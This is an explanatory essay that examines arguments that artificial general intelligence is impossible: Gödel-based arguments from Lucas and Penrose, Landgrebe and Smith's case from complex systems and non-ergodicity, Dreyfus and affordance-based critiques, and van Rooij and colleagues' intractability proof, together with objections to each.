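The earlier paper proposes a test, which Mappouras calls the Turing Test 2.0, and it's more useful than the proof. It has three rules:

1. The testers give the system a known set of abilities.
2. They also give it information that it doesn't yet know how to use, but which is enough to work out a new ability.
3. After that, nobody helps it.

The system passes if it works out the new ability and can still use it later. One of Mappouras's examples is binary search, a quick way to find an item in a sorted list. You look at the middle item, see which half your item must be in, discard the other half and repeat. Finding a name in a list of a million takes about 20 looks. A system that could only check names one by one would pass if it worked out this method after learning that the list was sorted.

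Binary search is a combination too. It consists of comparing two items and picking a midpoint, both of which a system might well know how to do already. Only the order and the purpose are new. Mappouras counts its discovery as new functionality, and he is surely right. But then some combinations do count as new functionality, so the defence of the theorem fails.

The interviewer, Robert Marks, suggested that an AI would indisputably show creativity if it solved a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Mappouras agreed, though he worried that the system might have found someone else's proof online. But any proof is a combination of permitted logical steps, so under the rule that combinations don't count, no proof could show creativity, whether a machine or a person found it.

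### New concepts

*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a subtler version of the argument. It argues that an algorithm working on a finite stock of symbols must fail at an essential class of decisions, because it can't invent basic concepts that its symbols don't already express. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) makes a related argument, that an algorithm's model of the world *is* its world. On this view, an algorithm can't step back from a problem and see it in a different way, as a person who is stuck can.

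This comes closer to what people admire in great scientists, since Einstein did more than rearrange Newton's equations. But an algorithm's symbols are not the same as its concepts. The adding network started with arbitrary symbols for the numbers, and training arranged them around several circles, though nobody had given the network the idea of a circle. The circles were possible from the start, because the weights could always have taken those values, but every novel is also a possible arrangement of the alphabet, and we still give novelists credit. A few circles are a long way from relativity, and they show only that a fixed algorithm can end up with a representation that nobody put in.

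### Gödel's theorem

The older argument from logic starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, which nobody disputes. Koellner (2018) describes Gödel's discovery and the definition of a Turing machine as two developments that made it possible to ask precisely whether a machine could do what a mind does in mathematics.

Gödel studied formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough for a computer to check. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its language. Such a system also can't prove its own consistency.

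Gödel got there by turning statements into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and we can pack them into one number by using them as powers of the first three primes:

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

Anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way, so a claim such as "this formula has a proof" becomes a claim about numbers, which a system for arithmetic can express. For any such system F, Gödel could construct a formula G that amounts to the claim "G has no proof in F".

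Suppose F did prove G. Then a proof would exist, and F could confirm this by calculation, so F would also prove that G has a proof. But that is the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. And since that's all G claims, G is true. (Showing that F can't disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936 by using a different formula.)

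### The mathematician and the machine

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that "minds cannot be explained as machines". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can do all the mathematics that a certain mathematician can do.
2. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are those of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
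4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, and the supposition was wrong.

The argument doesn't depend on which machine we choose. Someone could build a better one by adding G to the axioms, but that machine would have its own Gödel formula. Building in a rule that keeps adding such formulas doesn't help either, because the result is still a machine and has a Gödel formula too. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the original paper, Lucas (2003) admits that a theorem of Turing's would have been easier to prove and applies to machines more directly. He chose Gödel's because it gave him "something more".

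Turing considered this kind of argument in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved people are free of them. He also thought that outdoing one machine was a small victory, since another machine might well be able to prove the formula that the first could not.

### How the mathematician would know

The main objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and the machine can prove that too. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains that formalising this "if" statement inside the system is an essential part of proving that the system can't establish its own consistency. Computers have also handled the reasoning in practice, as when the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a program in 1986 to check a complete proof of Gödel's first theorem.

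To get from the "if" statement to G, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960. We may be confident that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but the F in Lucas's argument would have to capture everything a particular mathematician could ever prove. It might be a program of billions of lines with no obvious structure, such as a simulation of her brain. She could study it for the rest of her life without finding out whether it contained a contradiction.

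Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms that he hoped would provide a foundation for arithmetic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that anyone who claims a machine is equivalent to a mind must also claim that the machine is consistent. His reason was that in standard logic an inconsistent system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, and people don't believe everything. But people do hold contradictory beliefs, notice some of the contradictions and change their minds. A machine can do the same, revising its conclusions instead of treating each one as final. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop such a machine from reaching G, because the theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible,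 it cannot also be intelligent".

The same argument can be applied to people. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it's true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers, or that his mind worked on different principles from theirs.

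Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas did, that either the human mind can outdo every machine in mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) examines this conclusion in detail. Gödel favoured the first possibility but didn't think his theorem proved it. The second doesn't seem absurd, since we have no guarantee that people can solve every problem they can write down.

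### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he offered a new form of it, which tries to avoid having to check F for contradictions:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some system F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound.
3. Then F′, which is F together with the assumption "I am F", is also sound.
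4. So the Gödel formula of F′ is true.
5. I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, so F′ ought to be able to prove it. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel formula.
6. So I am not F.

This is cleverer than Lucas's version because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a huge program. But it does require us to know that our own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if we don't suppose that we are machines. Any reasoner that is certain it is sound, and can apply Gödel's argument to that certainty, will contradict itself, whatever it's made of. It seems better to give up the certainty, which mathematicians already have reason to doubt because they sometimes make mistakes.

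Penrose's argument also requires a process in the brain that no computer can imitate. Known physics doesn't seem to include one, so he proposed that a future theory of quantum gravity would. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the process occurs in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would collapse within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others disputed the calculation. Even if the states lasted long enough, someone would still have to discover the uncomputable physics.

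### What a successful proof would rule out

Suppose one of these arguments did work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if Lucas were right, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle. The argument that a computer could be intelligent by simulating a brain would also fail. These would be major discoveries about the mind, but we would learn little from them about which jobs a computer can do.

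Suppose a finite list of tasks has a limit on the length of each input, including the conversation so far, and every input has at least one acceptable response that someone could write down. A table of those responses can do every task on the list, and a table is an algorithm. The table would be far too large to build, like Blockhead's, but since it exists in principle, no theorem about *all* algorithms can rule out success on the list. This holds even if a task requires a particular Gödel formula, since a program can contain an instruction to print it. Gödel's theorem rules out a single consistent system that proves every truth of arithmetic, which no job requires.

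*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that a finite system of symbols can't generate, on its own, a certain proposition about its own limits, and that every extension of the system has another such proposition it can't generate. The paper is unusually clear about the scope of this result, calling it "existential, not total" because the system may still generate many other theorems. It also calls the missing one "arguably the most consequential theorem a system could need", which seems exaggerated. A system could run a hospital without it, and someone outside the system could point it out if it ever mattered.

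The proof by Mappouras and Rossides would rule out even less if it relied on the rule that combinations don't count. A computer could score 100% in all ten areas of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, outperform people at most paid work, and still lack the property Mappouras and Rossides define. Using the theorem to predict what AI will fail at would require naming a task that can't be done by combining simpler steps, and neither the definition nor the proof identifies one.

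In his 1961 paper, Lucas accepted that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, though he would have said it was no longer a machine. It could still be an AGI if AGI is defined by what a system can do.

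## The case that minds and their surroundings cannot be modelled

A table of acceptable responses may exist in principle, but a person or a training process would have to fill it in. Jobst Landgrebe, a doctor and biochemist who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that this can never happen. In their view, no one could ever obtain the right program, though they don't deny that a computer could run it.

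In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In October 2026, they restated the argument and answered newer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

### Logic systems and complex systems

A logic system, in their vocabulary, is one whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A pendulum clock is a logic system, and so is a computer, even if its program contains billions of numbers. Equations can capture a complex system only in part. The philosopher Jonathan Simon reviewed the book for the journal *Dialectica*, and Simon (2023) lists the seven features that they think make a system complex:

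- It evolves, gaining and losing parts as it goes.
- Its parts are of different kinds, and how they interact depends on the kind.
- Several physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which roughly means that an average over many cases doesn't tell you what one case will do.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- The boundary between it and its surroundings keeps shifting.
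- It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a huge one later.

Landgrebe and Smith think that people have all seven features. Their argument then goes:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can make an adequate model of a complex system.
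4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

An "adequate" model is one accurate enough for its task. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates part of the weather. They also count LLMs as partial models, good at producing mostly correct syntax. They think faster computers wouldn't help, because we would still lack an adequate model.

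Biology offers some support for step 3. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), whose anonymous author was largely unconvinced by the book, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped every connection between them but still couldn't model the worm's behaviour.

### A bet that pays on average and ruins most players

Of the seven features, Landgrebe and Smith rely most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times will get an average of about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each.

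Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble they take from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with, say, $100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the game seems to pay 5% a round. After two rounds there are four equally likely results:

| Tosses | Money |
|---|---|
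| Heads, heads | $225 |
| Heads, tails | $90 |
| Tails, heads | $90 |
| Tails, tails | $36 |

The average of the four is $110.25, which is what two rounds of 5% growth would give. But three of the four players have lost money. A head and a tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player who threw 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for most of the average.

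So an average over many people can be a terrible guide to what will happen to one of them. But this gamble is easy to model, because the coin never changes and a few lines of code describe it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. The gamble illustrates what "non-ergodic" means, but it gives no reason to think that non-ergodic processes cannot be modelled.

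### From the gamble to machine learning

Developers can measure a system's error only on the examples they have. Suppose a spam filter misjudges 10 emails out of 1,000, an error rate of 1%. The rate should stay near 1% if next year's emails are like these, but if spammers change their wording, the 1% is a poor guide to the filter's future error rate. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those in which it is used.

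Landgrebe and Smith argue that a system dealing with people will always face such a shift, because human behaviour and surroundings are non-ergodic. According to their book, new behaviour can emerge at any stage of a conversation, so developers would have to sample from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

Non-ergodicity doesn't imply distribution shift, although the argument that minds and their surroundings cannot be modelled treats it as if it did. Imagine a box with equal numbers of two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Anyone who takes a coin and keeps tossing it will see only heads or only tails, while the average over everybody is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. But a program trained on the records of many earlier players would learn to predict all the other tosses correctly from the first. The next player's coin comes from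 the same box, so there is no distribution shift.

The world changes, so real systems do meet distribution shift, whatever its source. How much damage this does is a separate question. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that a model applied to data from a different distribution "will compute undesired outputs". In their 2026 paper, they wrote more carefully that good results in training and testing provide "no guarantee as to future performance". This later claim is right, but it can't support the conclusion that AGI is impossible. A surgeon may perform her next operation well even though her record doesn't guarantee it.

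### Their answer to brain simulation

The argument that a computer could be intelligent by simulating a brain seems to contradict this case. Landgrebe and Smith insist that they are strict materialists and that their case doesn't depend on a non-physical mind. They also claim that modern physics doesn't support the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, on which the simulation argument depends.

Their better answer is that the principle only helps someone who already has the right equations and knows the starting state of the brain and of everything it exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has such equations or could measure that starting state.

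This makes a particle-by-particle copy of a brain look hopeless. But the simulation argument was only meant to show that AGI is possible in principle, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that point. They "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known", only that nobody will ever know them.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through life and couldn't forecast its surroundings. But it wouldn't need to forecast them to be intelligent, since the original brain is intelligent and can't forecast them either.

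Landgrebe and Smith respond similarly to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. They correctly point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. They also say it assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation keeps changing. But much of that change disappears if the input includes more of the context. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes every few years, but if the input also includes that day's newspaper, the relation between input and answer is much more stable, because a change of prime minister is then a change in the input.

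### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked AI on related grounds since 1965, when the field consisted mostly of hand-written programs. He argued that skilled action isn't rule-following. A learner driver might follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, but an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the car and often can't state any rule. Dreyfus thought that the expert had stopped using the rules, whereas a common explanation is that she still follows them without noticing. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sums up Dreyfus's position as the view that computers may know *that* something is so but will never know *how*.

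Rules also need someone to judge when they apply. A driver should stop at a red light, but perhaps not if a police officer is waving her through. If a child has just run into the road, she should stop after all. Each exception can have exceptions of its own. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, credit Dreyfus with identifying this difficulty. Philosophers and AI researchers call it the frame problem, the problem of how a machine can tell which facts matter in a given situation.

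The history of AI largely supports Dreyfus, since the hand-written rules of symbolic AI did badly in everyday situations. But even if he was right about people, it doesn't follow that a machine must work as they do. Chess masters may see good moves without applying rules, but Deep Blue beat the best of them with mostly hand-written rules.

Much of Dreyfus's criticism does not apply to a learned system, because nobody has to state the rules of the skill. Training adjusts the weights until the system responds well, which is closer to how the experienced driver learned. Dreyfus recognised this, and by 1992 he considered neural networks a more serious prospect than symbolic AI, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Only experiments can settle this, because it is a question of how well the networks learn.

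Dreyfus's main argument is therefore against prescribed logic at the level of the task. Someone who thinks general intelligence has to work without a prescribed procedure could cite him in support and still expect a learned system to become generally intelligent.

### The uses of a screwdriver

Roli and colleagues base their argument on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. They believe it applies to every algorithm, including those that control robots. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape mud off a boot, and nobody could write down every use it might have. Roli and colleagues infer that an algorithm can't deal with these uses because no one can list them in advance. They conclude that only living things can find and exploit new affordances, and that AGI is out of reach for AI in its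 present algorithmic form. They allow that computers might still acquire "quite impressive and general abilities".

Kauffman and Roli, in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, give the example of an engine block. It can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, crack coconuts on its corners or hold down papers. These uses have no natural order, and no one can deduce from the block's use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts.

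All of that seems true, and it's a serious problem for a program that chooses from a prewritten list of uses. But the lack of a complete list doesn't rule out an algorithm. Nobody can list every sum, yet a short program can do any of them. Roli and colleagues could reply that sums follow a rule and uses don't. Even so, a machine only has to recognise *some* good new uses when it needs them. People don't know every use of a screwdriver, and they can't deduce new ones from old ones any more than a machine can. They notice that it is long, stiff and thin, and that they need something like that for the gap under the door.

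Roboticists have tried to give machines this ability. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* (2022) starts from the same observation as Roli and colleagues, that engineers can't anticipate everything in an open environment, and concludes that a robot should explore and learn for itself what objects afford. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022) explains how an agent without a hammer could find a substitute. The agent would search its memory for objects that had felt most like a hammer during the relevant movements and choose a rock, without anyone having to list rocks as tools for driving nails. The method depends on similarity, so it may miss uses that resemble nothing in the robot's experience, but people often miss those too.

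Roli and colleagues give another example, a type of number puzzle in which 8809 = 6 and 7111 = 0, and the solver has to find the value of 2581. Algebra doesn't help. The solver has to look at the shapes of the digits and count the closed loops, which gives 2, because the 8 has two and the other digits have none. Roli and colleagues think this kind of switch between ways of seeing is an insight, and that insight isn't algorithmic. A program that only does algebra will never detect the loops, but the example doesn't show that a program that handles both images and numbers can't.

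They also argue that a general intelligence would have to choose its own goals, and so would have to want something. Organisms want things because they have to keep themselves alive. Jaeger still held a related view in July 2026. He said on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*) that the fundamental difference between living things and AI is that living things can judge which problems are worth solving.

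This objection applies to learned systems as much as to hand-written ones, since training a network doesn't give it a life to protect. How much the objection matters depends on the definition of AGI. Roli and colleagues' definition includes setting and adjusting one's own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas of ability don't include this, so a machine could score 100% on their test even if people chose all its goals.

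| Argument | Does it apply to hand-written rules? | Does it apply to learned systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled action isn't rule-following (Dreyfus) | Yes, though Deep Blue shows that rules can sometimes do the job another way | Mostly no, because nobody has to write the rules |
| Nobody can list an object's uses in advance (Roli and colleagues) | Yes, if the program depends on such a list | Not as it stands, because a system can judge a new use by its likeness to old ones |
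| Only living things have goals of their own (Roli and colleagues) | Yes, if AGI requires such goals | Yes, on the same condition |
| Nobody can write equations for a complex system (Landgrebe and Smith) | Yes | Only if training can't find a good enough model either |
| Training data can't represent a changing world (Landgrebe and Smith) | No, because such rules don't come from training data, though they go out of date too | Yes, to an extent that experiments have to measure |

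Landgrebe and Smith's point about training data is the most important one for the AI systems of 2026, because it is an objection to the method used to build them.

### Does a model have to be perfect?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist, thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown much less than they claim. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he says their book mixes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that there can't be one. Only the second claim would make AGI impossible, and he thinks their evidence supports only the first. For example, they write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves room for types that nobody has discovered.

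Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second claim. They compare it to the result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. But mathematicians have proved that result, and Rapaport points out that the book contains no similar proof about complex systems. Instead, Landgrebe and Smith appeal to the opinions of physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and to the size of the breakthrough required. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they say the breakthrough would have to be a greater revolution than the invention of calculus, and that they are "not holding [their] breath". Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

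The 2026 paper doesn't remove the ambiguity. It describes its claim as universal, meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but it also says that the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Whether the models can be obtained in practice depends on people and their methods, which can change.

Rapaport's other objection is that AGI may not need very accurate models. The book says that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have that, and most of us accept lifts from them. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek: someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing, and would find the information a distraction. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder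 is long enough. (He isn't an enthusiast for LLMs. In 2024 he thought that they only simulated understanding on the surface, and that AGI would probably need a combination of methods.)

Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection. They say nobody can explain how even a foraging parrot handles a new situation at the first attempt, so nobody knows how to imitate it at any level of accuracy. This is a fair correction, since their definition of an adequate model allows errors that don't matter for its purpose. But it makes their conclusion harder to establish. If the purpose is to do about as well as an ordinary person, they have to show that every obtainable model falls short of that standard, and general facts about chaos and ergodicity don't show this.

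The parrot also raises the question of whether engineers need to understand a system to build it. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith include steam engines among the systems that mathematics can't fully analyse, and people built those with great success. Neural networks are a clearer case. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add and only afterwards found out how it did so. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the trained network is itself the model, and they'd be right. But then a model can exist without anybody having written its equations, so our inability to write them doesn't prove that no model is possible.

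### People also have to muddle through

If no system that learns from a limited sample of the past can cope with a changing world, people ought to fail too. Their experience is finite, and the human brain evolved long before cars, contracts or mobile phones existed, yet people learned to use all of them.

Landgrebe and Smith say that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market. In his review, Simon replies that whether they do depends on what coping means. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of these systems, people don't cope. They can't tell whether it will rain on their street a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by like this, people do cope, but they don't need an adequate model to do it, and a computer might manage it too. Simon notes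 that computer models, though imperfect, are arguably the best means people have of coping with hurricanes.

He makes a similar point about imitating the brain. Forecasters can't say where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, a machine might have the human kind of intelligence even if it can't predict what a particular person will decide. Uploading a person's mind would require that individual accuracy, but an AGI only has to behave as human minds generally do.

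Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But people are well prepared for most new situations, both by evolution and by what they learned in childhood. When they are less prepared, they often do badly, as adults often do on their first day of skiing.

There may still be a large difference in degree, since people seem to need far fewer examples than LLMs do and keep learning from day to day. But a learned system doesn't have to treat the world as fixed either. Like the program with the trick coins, it can learn from its training how to use what it observes later, as LLMs do when they pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Developers can also retrain a system as the world changes.

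Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the claim that only a complex system can be intelligent and that a computer, as a logic system, isn't complex. Simon doubts that computers lack the relevant complexity, and points out that training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, because the weights can settle in one region and never leave it, so the result depends on where they started. Training can also be chaotic or close to it. If intelligence requires these features, some computer processes already have at least some of them.

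### A prediction from 2019

In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith applied the argument to conversation, which they considered a necessary part of AGI. They named three "insurmountable" hurdles to training a machine to converse convincingly:

1. Conversation doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
2. Human conversation varies so much that there could never be enough training data.
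3. Much of what people mean is implicit, so a machine can't learn it from the words alone.

Landgrebe and Smith added that recent advances in machine learning had changed nothing. Six years later, GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test. Typing to a judge for a few minutes is much easier than mastering conversation "in its full generality", which is what they said was impossible, and they still deny that chatbots really take part in conversations. But the judges' verdict seems to show that a machine can converse convincingly, which the hurdles were supposed to prevent.

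The second hurdle was the least convincing. A learner needs to see only a tiny fraction of all conversations if they have patterns in common. The model that adds three ten-digit numbers can't have seen more than a tiny share of the possible sums, yet it gets many of them right. Nobody could collect all the variety in human conversation, as Landgrebe and Smith argued, but they were wrong to infer that a machine would need it.

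This shows that their premises can lead to false predictions, though it doesn't refute their whole case, since AGI requires more than conversation. Their argument gives no way to predict how much a partial model can do, and partial models turned out to do far more than they expected.

### What they concede about benchmarks

Much of the 2026 paper is about flaws in the tests that companies use to show progress, such as test answers appearing in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith think these flaws greatly weaken the evidence for general intelligence, but they say the flaws shouldn't be treated as proof of their own thesis. A faulty test can't establish whether an ability is present or absent. They also acknowledge that models still have some success, though less, on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

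They do make a new prediction, which is that machines will fail if researchers keep renewing their tests with material held back from training. In their view, machines can't deal with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long question to a chatbot is a sequence of words that nobody has written before. They presumably mean problems of a kind that the training didn't cover. That claim is much more interesting, and experiments can test it, unlike the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible.

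## The case that training on data will not produce it

Some critics think, contrary to Landgrebe and Smith, that a program with general intelligence could exist, but agree with them that engineers will not find it by training on data as they do now. One group has published a mathematical proof that the search for such a program is hopeless. Others argue that present systems lack a particular part, and propose what to add. These two arguments conflict, because the proof is meant to cover every method, including those that add the missing parts.

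### A very easy exam

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) begin their proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* by granting that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist in principle. They give this possibility little weight, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "flying pigs are also possible in principle".

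They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, whose working conditions are far better than any real engineer's. Dr Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning:

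- The inputs are a way of drawing examples and a number K, which is the length of the longest program the engineer can store.
- The task is to find a program, no longer than K, that behaves as a person might slightly more often than chance would.

In symbols, a situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The program A succeeds if

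Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the required improvement on it. The learning method only has to produce a successful program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose that situations are 100 bits long and that there are 16 possible behaviours, 4 of which a person might show in a given situation. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n (here 1%), the program has to be right 26% of the time, and the method has to find such a program only once in every hundred attempts. If even this is infeasible, so is producing a machine that matches people closely.

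### Borrowing the difficulty from another problem

Van Rooij and colleagues prove their result by reduction, a standard technique in computer science. To show that a problem is hard, you show that a fast way to solve it would also give you a fast way to solve another problem already known to be hard.

The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. You can draw as many strings of bits as you like, each with a label of 0 or 1. You also have a promise that one of two things is true:

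1. Some short, fast program predicts every label correctly.
2. No short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

It can be hard to tell whether labels are random or follow a simple rule, because a simple rule can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know it. Encryption relies on the same effect. You could try every short program in turn, but, as with the limited version of AIXI, that would take far too long.

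Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and set K to the maximum program length in the promise.
2. Run the learning method on these examples to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples and count how many labels it gets right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
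5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that no short program beats chance.

This procedure would almost always give the right answer. If a perfect program exists, the learning method will at least occasionally find one that beats chance. With a success rate of 1% per run, the probability that all 500 runs fail is below 1%. If no short program beats chance, the best one in step 4 can't either, and testing it on the fresh examples will show this. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, so AI-by-Learning doesn't have one either.

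### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². A number of steps that grows like 2^n soon becomes far larger. At n = 10, n² is 100 and 2^n is 1,024. At n = 100, n² is only 10,000, but 2^n is about 10^30, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

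Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as filling in an enormous sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem concerns what is feasible in practice, since Dr Ingenia could in principle solve the problem by trying every program up to length K. It limits only the search for the program, which might run quickly once found. It also gives a rate of growth but no size at which the trouble starts, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether situations of a thousand bits are already too long. Finally, it is a worst-case result, meaning that every fast method must fail on *some* supply of examples but may do very well on others.

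Van Rooij and colleagues go much further. They write that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately, and that people who find their AI very human-like aren't testing it critically enough. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest tell psychologists that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

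### Whose behaviour?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the word "behaviour" changes its meaning during the proof. At the start, the examples show what people do, but in the reduction they are whatever strings and labels the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The proof therefore needs a method that can learn from almost any set of examples. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly but was useless for everything else would not help with step 2 of the reduction, so the proof does not rule it out.

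Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs", and the same proof would show that nobody can train a computer to label them, although engineers did so in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey, which is trivial.

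A similar confusion would arise with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, such as "Ann comes to the party or Bob stays at home", can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard in general. But if every condition involves at most two people, a fast method always works, however many guests there are. So the fact that SAT is hard in general doesn't show that a particular guest list is hard to plan for.

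Van Rooij stresses that the distributions in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate examples from them quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak, because it allows behaviour that no human shows, such as responding to everything with the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour has much more structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the grammar of a language.

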